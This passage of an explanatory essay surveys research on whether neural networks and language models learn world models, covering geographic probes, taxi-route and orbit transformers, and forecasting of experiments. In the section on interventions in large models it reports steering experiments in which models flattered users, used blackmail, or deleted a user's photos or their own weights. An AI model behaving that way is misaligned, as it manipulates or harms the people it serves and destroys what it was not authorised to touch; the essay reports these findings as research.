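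The usual score for such predictions is R², the share of the variation that they account for. An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. For places around the world, the linear probes scored from 0.88 for the smallest model to 0.91 for the largest. For years of death, they scored from 0.79 to 0.84. Scores for places within New York City were much lower, from 0.22 to 0.36. More complex probes did hardly any better.

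Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe's high score could be misleading. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could learn that the feature for France goes with latitude 46 and the feature for Kenya with latitude 0, and so put every French town in the middle of France. It would score well, but the map would exist only in the probe. The researchers therefore tested the probe on each country after fitting it without that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised this error from 7% to 16%, where random predictions would give 50%. The probe tended to get a country's direction right but its position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

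They also found individual neurons that track place or time, and they intervened on a few of them in the smallest model. In prompts that ended by saying a song, film or book was "written in 19", setting one neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted. Switching off a neuron that tracks location worsened the model's predictions most in passages such as one about Mount Etna being among the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, where the probability of the word "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its original value.

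Other methods find similar structure. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curved shapes instead of straight lines to Llama-2's activations, and recovers the release dates of songs, films and books. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the vectors that commercial models produce to represent whole texts, without probes. Subtracting the vectors of texts at one end of a period from those at the other gives a direction, and other texts fall along it in roughly chronological order. If such a simple calculation can recover dates, producing that information may not require a sophisticated network.

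### What word statistics already contain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. "Paris" has the same vector in a sentence about France as in one about Texas. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors, so no network processed the name.

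The averaged vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. These scores are well below Llama-2's but far above zero. Some of this information comes from associations with particular words. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west have vectors closer to those of the American universities "ucla" and "purdue".

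An average of word vectors can't distinguish between places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also tried using one vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors are static too, but each name has already been matched to the right place or person. The table compares the methods on the names that have such a vector.

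| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error for places | R², year of death | Typical error for years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

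The article vectors match the smaller language model on places and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on years of death.

Most of the language models' advantage over word vectors comes from sorting names into the right country or century. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96, higher than any of the models achieved. Knowing only the century of death would give an almost perfect score for years. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for the averaged word vectors. Within centuries, none of the methods Barenholtz compared on the full set of names had a correlation above 0.12.

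Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about countries was therefore justified. Barenholtz also left out whole continents when fitting the probes, and every method then did worse than always guessing the average position of the test places. If Llama-2 contained a single linear map of the globe, probes on it should have done better.

But Llama-2 does seem to encode some geographic information that word statistics of this kind don't explain. Its typical error is less than a third of the article vectors' error, roughly the distance from London to Zurich rather than from London to Athens. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what static word vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. The original probe mainly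 separated countries, so it understated how much local detail the activations contain.

People surveyed the world, named its places and wrote about them, usually mentioning nearby places together. A rough map was therefore in the text before anyone trained Llama-2 on it, and a program that only counts which words appear near each other can recover it. Finding the map inside Llama-2 shows that the model retained it, but not that the model discovered it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly say that more work is needed to show that the representations in Gurnee and Tegmark's study are learned, in the sense they use.

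This fits Pearl's account quite well, but "summary" has to cover more than it does in his hospital example. Doctors who write papers intend to interpret their data, whereas people who write "learnt" don't intend to record a longitude. If a program recovers a map from scattered, unintended clues like this spelling, it has combined them into something that the individual writers did not set out to say. However, Wikipedia and other sources also state where places are, so experiments on well-known places can't show how much of Llama-2's map comes from such clues and how much from explicit statements.

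### Interventions on large models

Barenholtz's control applies only to what probes can read. It does not undermine the Othello results, and he says that his comparisons do not address them. Averaging the vectors of the moves in a game would discard their order, and the colour of the discs depends on that order. More importantly, a static vector has no output, so it cannot reproduce an experiment in which editing a network's activations changes what the network does.

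Barenholtz discusses two 2026 studies of such experiments on models much larger than Othello-GPT. In one, Sofroniew and colleagues used stories that conveyed an emotion without naming it to identify directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to emotions. In the other, Tagliabue and colleagues looked for a "pain direction" in 25 models, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, by comparing sentences about painful situations with sentences about other things.

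Static vectors could detect much of the emotion and pain in text. They identified the right one of 12 emotions in 41 to 51% of stories written to the same instructions, compared with about 8% by guessing. Given a sentence about pain and one from the comparison set, they scored the pain sentence higher 85 to 88% of the time, compared with 91 to 100% for the language models. The static vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense pleasure (66 to 71%).

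But both teams also reported effects on behaviour. The emotion directions influenced how often Claude flattered users or used blackmail. Adding the pain direction to a model's activations made it write about its own worthlessness, and models altered this way chose actions that deleted a user's photos or their own weights.

These effects go beyond decoding but are hard to interpret. A direction that made gloomy words more likely would also produce gloomy sentences, and Barenholtz cites a suggestion that emotion directions work this way. That would explain the talk of worthlessness more easily than the deleted photos. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios that changed one quantity but kept the wording almost the same, and these cannot be tested with averaged word vectors.

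The Othello experiments are more informative because the rules of the game determine every move that should become legal or illegal after an edit, so the researchers could check whether the network's predictions agreed. Nobody can calculate what a language model should write after a push towards despair, but facts about places and dates would allow a stricter test. If someone changed a song's date inside a model, the singer's age and the recording format should change too. Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with the time neuron came close to this, but it measured only the predicted decade.

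## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

To find out what a network can discover without a written description to copy, researchers train a transformer from scratch on raw sequences that follow a known rule, such as a taxi's turns or a planet's positions. They can then compare what it learned with that rule.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N, NW, E". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third from random walks. On new trips, 96% to 99% of the transformers' routes were valid, and the one trained on shortest routes found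 the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a game to show that making legal moves is weak evidence of knowing the map. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore used two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different situations, and checks whether the network recognises continuations that are legal after one but not the other. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

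| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression score | Distinction score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

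Vafa and colleagues then used 6,400 routes generated by the network trained on random routes to reconstruct its street map. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half its turns, so MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) overstated the result when it reported that detours made all the navigation models fail. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so they offer little information about how to recover from one, much as hospital records contain few deliberately wrong treatments. Random routes are more like an experiment because they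 do include wrong turns.

The random routes also supplied far more data, so the type of route may not explain the whole difference. But the network trained on routes in varying traffic had 14 times as many training tokens as the one trained on shortest routes, and it handled detours no better. Results in Othello were similar. A network trained on championship games failed immediately when the researchers forced some of its moves, while one trained on random games played almost perfectly.

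### The map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network trained on random routes and concluded that it had something like an accurate map but could still get lost. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. To look for streets, they activated the direction for one intersection and gave the network a turn. For 77% of streets, the direction for the correct next intersection then responded most strongly.

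The network uses this map. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to place the taxi next to its destination, the network could make the turn that finished the journey. They also found a kind of compass that tracks the direction of the destination. Disabling it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

The errors came mainly from the network losing track of the taxi's position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activations, so their signals interfere with each other. The signal for the taxi's true position becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in the training data met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the routes that produced the strange map. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of those routes. Clearing the interfering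 signals reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error.

Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network had the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The strange street map is therefore poor evidence that this network lacks a map of Manhattan. The same kind of error might also explain the failures of a network trained only on shortest routes, because any detour is unfamiliar to it. However, the detailed analysis covered only the network that coped best.

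The design of transformers may make such errors more likely. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer can look back at every earlier token, so ordinary training doesn't force it to keep a compact summary of the current situation. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, they got a more coherent map from the same taxi data.

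### The inductive bias probe

A network that contains a map may not rely on it when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends towards when several rules fit the data. The probe checks whether a network tends towards rules that depend on the true state of the world.

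One of their test cases is an object moving along a line. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. The frog starts on the first pad, so "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on the second. The researchers first train a network to predict the next call. They then test it as follows:

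1. Give each pad a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Choose 100 sequences of calls and pair each with the label of the pad where the frog ends up.
3. Train the network further on these 100 examples, which is called fine-tuning.
4. Have the network predict labels for other sequences.
5. Repeat this with new labels until there are 100 fine-tuned networks.

If a network extrapolates from the frog's position, it should give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label, whatever that label is. Let m(x) be the predicted label for a sequence x, and s(x) the pad where it ends. The two scores are

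P(m(x) = m(x′) | s(x) = s(x′))

1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | s(x) ≠ s(x′))

which measure whether the network treats the same state alike and different states differently. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction for the next call was always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary from one step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than one with no Othello training (0.71 and 0.84).

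The Othello networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. Distinguishing such boards does little to help a network that only has to predict legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

Another result from Vafa and colleagues suggests that the probe understates what the Othello network learned. They trained networks to judge which player had more discs on the board. The transformer that had been trained on Othello got 96% right, compared with 75% for the one that had not. The probe's random labels may make it unusually hard to use knowledge of the board, because two boards that differ by one disc can have opposite labels. Earlier experiments that edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board had also shown that the network uses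 it to choose moves.

### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also governs tides and cannonballs. In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

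Under Newton's laws, the future of an orbit depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. In the inductive bias probe, the fine-tuned networks showed little tendency to extrapolate from these quantities. They often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. Newton's law says that

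F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. To find out what law the network's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many formulas for a short one that fits. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

In the first of these formulas, the force doesn't depend on distance. The sines and cosines don't show that the network calculates them, since they were among the few operations that the search program could use. But no single sensible law fitted the predictions. An easier version, with two bodies of similar mass, also failed to produce Newton's law.

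A method that started with the right variables found the law from the same data. The researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and it predicted the forces well by looking up the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law in all five samples.

### Whether fine-tuning damages what the network learned

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test itself caused much of this failure. Fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad result afterwards may not reflect what the network contained before. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations.

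On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions found a 1/r² term and a leftover term that isn't in Newton's law. The fine-tuning examples all had stars of the same mass. Internò and colleagues found that training on these examples had weakened the network's representations of speed and distance.

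Testing a network by fine-tuning it can also overstate what it had already learned. In a simulation of exploding stars, a network had learned so little that a linear probe's estimates of energy were off by 140% on average. Fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, because the network learned the new task during the test.

The formulas with sines and cosines are therefore weak evidence about what the orbit network had learned before fine-tuning. But the linear probe doesn't show that the network had found Newton's law either. The probe's average error was about 25%, and the researchers had to train it on examples of force. Vafa and colleagues' result still matters to anyone who plans to train a network on raw data and then fine-tune it for new tasks, because that procedure failed.

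### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem. To treat positions like words, Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own token. Each token's vector is random when training starts, so the vector for bin 3,500 is no more like the one for bin 3,501 than the one for bin 6,000. The network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours.

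The network had learned the coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the trained network's token vectors and recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from these recovered coordinates broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such imprecise coordinates.

More data improved the map, and more bins made it worse. In small experiments on a simpler kind of motion, the error followed

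1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

A network that takes coordinates as input, rather than bins, doesn't need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, and soon send the simulated planet into the sun or out of its orbit. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect input. It then predicted orbits better than networks using bins did.

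But accurate coordinates were not enough to produce a Newtonian network. Liu and colleagues used linear probes for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse, and found that what the network represented depended on how many earlier positions it could use.

| Positions available to the network | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| The last 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
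| The last 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, a network can work out which ellipse the planet is following and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. Two positions are too few for that, but they show where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving. If **r**ₜ is the position at step t, Δt the time between steps and M the star's mass, Newton's laws give approximately

**r**ₜ₊₁ = 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ − GM **r**ₜ Δt² / |**r**ₜ|³

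The first two terms on the right give the position the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the pull of the star. Suppose that GM is 1, Δt is 0.2, and the planet moves from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199). Without the pull, it would next reach (0.960, 0.397). With the pull, it reaches (0.921, 0.389), which is where a planet on a circular orbit would be. A network limited to two positions has to compute that correction, so it is unsurprising that researchers can read the force from its activations.

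Longer contexts gave more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than estimating a force from two. Training that rewards only accurate prediction therefore favours Kepler's method over Newton's when both are available.

The world in this experiment was also simpler than in Vafa and colleagues'. GM was 1 for every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues' stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's mass. The same two positions lead to different third positions around a light star and a heavy one, so a network given only two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately.

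The network did not produce an explicit law either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found the force because they knew to look for it. They speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in situations very different from its training data.

### Assumptions built into the learner

Kepler's and Newton's accounts both fit the simulated orbits, so the data could not determine which a network would learn. Liu and colleagues steered the network toward Newton's account by limiting its input to two positions. The limit builds in the assumption that the next position depends only on where the planet is and how it is moving, not on its longer history. They chose it because they knew that Newton's laws have this property.

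Other successful attempts also started with helpful assumptions. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network that recovered Kepler's relation between the size of an orbit and how often the planet completes it. The frequency should be proportional to the size raised to the power −1.5, and the network's fitted exponent was −1.4991. But its input included velocities as well as positions, so it did not have to learn that velocity matters.

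In general, data don't determine the hidden variables that produced them, because different sets of hidden variables can give the same observations. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) proves that, in its setting, a network can identify the right ones if it learns many tasks at once and both the network and the tasks favour simple functions.

Causal conclusions from observational data require assumptions for a similar reason, but the ambiguity is easier to resolve for planets. Testing a network on a cannonball or a planet with two suns could show whether it calculates forces or only fits ellipses, whereas more hospital records of the same kind would not reveal a hidden confounder. The orbit simulations had no confounders, so the limit that Pearl describes does not explain the networks' difficulties with them.

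Newton had help too, since he did not work from a list of positions alone and had Kepler's laws to start from.

### What small networks say about large ones

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and each learned only one kind of sequence. A larger network trained on more varied data might be more likely to learn a general law, because separate shortcuts for every task would be less efficient. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) offers some support for this. It describes a transformer trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, including fluids, shock waves and heat flow, without being given the underlying equations. The transformer made plausible predictions for physical systems that were not in its training data when it was given examples of how they behaved. Like the orbit network, though, it could have done this without representing the laws in the form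 physicists use.

Other kinds of system also show a gap between performance and understanding. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied programs that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart with a swinging pole, and that have a component for predicting the effects of their actions. Two of these programs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could perform well even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, performance on a task had no clear relation to prediction accuracy (correlation −0.11).

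Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of language models in the 2024 study, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it scored only 0.21 on the compression test, meaning that its answers about what could follow often differed between two sets of clues with the same meaning.

Researchers in the 2025 study gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. The prompt said that a planet was orbiting the sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Within each system, the force multiplied by the square of the distance is constant, so someone who thought of Newton's law could have filled in the rest with a calculator. The models had almost certainly learned that law from text, so the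 step they missed was recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

The small networks are therefore more informative about training on raw data than about language models. They can predict extremely well without learning a law that people would recognise, and they did better when researchers supplied the right variables or limited what the network could use. A physics textbook gives the same kind of help by naming mass and distance as the quantities that determine the force.

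## Inferring what no training document states

Unlike the networks that learned from taxi routes and orbits, language models have plenty of written descriptions of the world to draw on. If they only summarise these descriptions, as Pearl holds, they should not be able to state a fact that none of their training documents contains. Researchers have tested this by scattering clues to a hidden fact across thousands of training examples, and by asking models to predict the results of unpublished experiments.

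### What a text predictor has to guess

The training task itself gives some reason to expect models to learn more than human summaries. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, an article on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, gives the example of a hospital report. On the third day the patient became confused and began to tremble, and the report continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The doctor had the laboratory result when writing the next word, but a model has to predict that word without it, so it must judge how likely high ammonia is in such a patient. If the model gives "elevated" a probability of 0.7 and "normal" 0.2, and the next word is "normal", training shifts the network slightly towards whatever favoured "normal".

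Over many reports, a network gets the lowest training penalty when its probabilities match how often such patients really have high ammonia, whatever their doctors believed about the cause. A model trained on logs, tables of measurements and day-by-day accounts of an illness can therefore learn things their writers did not understand. The argument is weaker for statements of opinion, because the next word depends on what the writer thinks.

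Penalizing bad predictions rewards knowledge of physiology, but doesn't guarantee that the model will acquire it. It also rewards knowledge of doctors' habits. Doctors order an ammonia test when they suspect a particular problem, so a good predictor will learn to treat the order as evidence of that problem, which is an association on the first level of Pearl's ladder of causation. If Anyone Builds It concludes only that human text is not a fundamental limit, and leaves open whether language models can automate science.

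Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, start from the world instead of the training task. If s is the state of the world at some moment and x is what someone writes about it, then

x ~ P(x | s)

which means that the state determines how likely each description is. The sentence "He dropped the glass, and it shattered" records a whole glass in someone's hand, the act of letting go, and broken glass on the floor. A system with enough such sentences might work backwards from the words to the states, and to the rules by which one state leads to another.

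Alaswad and colleagues doubt that next-word prediction is enough for a model to infer what no training document states. Writers rarely give exact speeds or forces, and prose describes simultaneous events poorly. The same sentence could also describe many different states of the world, so more text may not show which one was real. Text should be better at conveying causes, the order of events and people's intentions.

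Their experiment adds little to this argument. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro won 11% of games of a newly invented number game against a program that won 79%, but the program had practised for 30,000 games and the language models had only read the rules.

### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or compass direction to a known city at least 2,000 km away, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. They added random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

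The distance from one known city places the unknown city somewhere on a circle. A second distance narrows the options to two points, and a third usually settles which is right. Someone with an atlas and the full list of distances could do this easily, but the model saw each distance separately in training. When the researchers asked it to name the city, they included no distances in the prompt and didn't let it write out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to pick out the city's local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right answer an average probability of 57%.

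In another experiment, the hidden facts were 19 arithmetic functions with random names, and each training example usually gave one input and one output. For a function that divides by three and rounds down, an example might pair 19 with 6. The models could write Python definitions of most of the simple functions, even ones with unusual constants, such as x + 883. They could also infer the input from the output, although they had trained only in the other direction. They struggled with functions that both multiply and add. When the examples came from a mixture of two functions with no names, the models identified the pair more often than the researchers' baseline but still did poorly.

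Combining evidence was hardest in the coin task, where each training example contained the result of a flip and the model had to learn whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. The models' direct answers were not very accurate, but this difference let the researchers correctly classify 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. The training examples never stated the coin's bias, so the models could not have learned it by repeating a human summary.

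Putting up to 200 examples in the prompt worked less well than training on them, so the models had probably not just recalled a few examples and reasoned from those. However, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) found in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that models usually generalise more flexibly from information in a prompt than from further training on it. Treutlein and colleagues had chosen tasks that would show learning during training, and did not let the models reason step by step about the examples in the prompt.

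Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose a more mundane explanation for these results. They repeated the city and function experiments on Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion adjustable numbers. Adding one learned vector to the model's activations wherever a code name appeared worked at least as well as ordinary further training. They suggest that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, for example, and that training finds a vector that steers the code name towards it. However, the vectors bore little resemblance to the difference between the activations for the real name and the code name, and training every layer of the network, rather than one, produced almost no ability to identify the cities or functions.

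If this account is right, the models mostly recognised Paris rather than discovering it, which they could do because people had already written so much about it. Newton's task was harder because he had no existing concept of gravity to match to the planets' positions. Even so, the experiments show that a language model can do more than repeat or average what its documents state.

Later studies found that models draw similar conclusions about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two examples from earlier work. One model trained on insecure code reported that its code was insecure, and another trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it lived in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they receive later. All these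 datasets concentrate the clues to one pattern. In ordinary training text, the clues are scattered among irrelevant documents, which probably makes such inferences harder, although Treutlein and colleagues note that the text's variety might also help.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Text can also pass on methods that a reader can apply to situations no text describes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, using a transformer that learned to imitate an expert program. Each training record concerned five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal connections. The expert set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used its results to choose the best action. The transformer never acted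 during training and only learned to predict the expert's next action.

In all the training records, D had no effect on E. The researchers then let the transformer act in worlds where E depended most strongly on D. It experimented on the variables, found the new connection and used it to get results close to the best possible. Its actions matched the best choice more often than they matched the choices of simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the highest E. In a version with ten variables, a signal marked the five that mattered. The transformer ran the right experiments even for sets of five that had never appeared together in the training records.

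The records this transformer read described interventions, so they contained information from the second level of Pearl's ladder from the start. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, reading about someone else's experiment does not turn its results into observational data. The transformer learned a method for finding causes from the records, but it learned that D affects E from its own experiments. In a further test, observing without intervening was not enough.

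TWICE, the model trained on intensive-care records, also had many actions to learn from, but it was mostly wrong about the intended effects of treatments, probably because doctors had chosen treatments based on things the chart didn't record. The expert program worked through the variables in order from a random starting point, so no hidden factor influenced both its experiments and their results.

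Explanations helped when the data were ambiguous. In one task, the object that earned a reward was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Transformers that also learned to predict explanations about shape chose the uniquely shaped object in later tests, where a different object was unique in each feature. Similarly, one sentence about how doctors prescribed a drug can determine how to read a table of deaths.

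Lampinen and colleagues got a similar result with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which, for instance, the feature that mattered was always colour or shape. It could then determine by experiment that texture mattered in a new case, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. However, these worlds were tiny, and the expert never made a mistake. The scientific literature is a less reliable source to learn from, partly because so many failed experiments go unpublished.

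### Forecasting unpublished results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can predict new findings, which they should be unable to do if they could only pass on what their sources had worked out. Its benchmark, BrainBench, pairs abstracts of recent papers with altered versions that report a different result. The researchers counted a model as choosing the version to which it gave the higher probability, calculated the same way as in training. Fifteen language models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts. Counting only answers from the people with the most relevant expertise raised the human score only to 66.2%.

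Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers were more likely to have appeared online as drafts before the models were trained. When the researchers kept only the sentences that differed, the scores fell sharply, so the wording of the results alone does not explain the models' performance.

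The rest of the abstract might have hinted at the result. Scientists write their opening sentences after they have their results, and they often introduce a question in a way that leads up to the answer. A model could pick up such hints with little knowledge of the brain. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, and took this as evidence that language models are general pattern learners. Reversed text still contains the neuroscience, so the finding doesn't show that the patterns are shallow. But the models seem to approach the task differently from people. The correlation between how difficult abstracts were for a model and for the experts was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

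Survey experiments largely avoid this problem because a model can receive the same messages and questions as the participants, and the researchers wrote these before they had any results. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 such experiments, then compared the simulated answers across conditions. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual effects. The 2026 study found that the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's training cut-off.

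These forecasts concern interventions, since they estimate how people's answers would change if researchers showed them a particular message. Correct forecasts for unpublished experiments are therefore second-level knowledge that the model could not have copied from a report of the results. They are fairly strong evidence against the strictest form of Pearl's prediction. They are still consistent with the ladder, because the training text describes many earlier experiments and everyday attempts to persuade people.

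The forecasts were better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Its predictions also correlated less closely with the results in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still about as closely as pooled expert forecasts did. A researcher could use such predictions to choose which message to test, but would still need the experiment to find out whether the message was worth using.

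Some newer studies do less to rule out the possibility that the model had read about the results. In Zhu, Hu and colleagues' *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), groups of simulated people discussed foreign-policy decisions, and the treatment effects had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. But the human results dated from 2022, so GPT-4o, the model in the main comparisons, may have learned them from text. One experiment also varied whether a policy's outcome was described as lives saved or lives lost, a famous psychology demonstration that the model may have read about too.

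Running new experiments gives much better control. In Bansal, Pareja and colleagues' *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), language models proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs and then carried them out. One change was to average two models' predictions instead of using one model's. Five language models predicted each program's new score from its code and the proposed change, and the researchers compared the predictions with the 269 usable results.

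| Model | R² | Right about better or worse | Predicted change per unit of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

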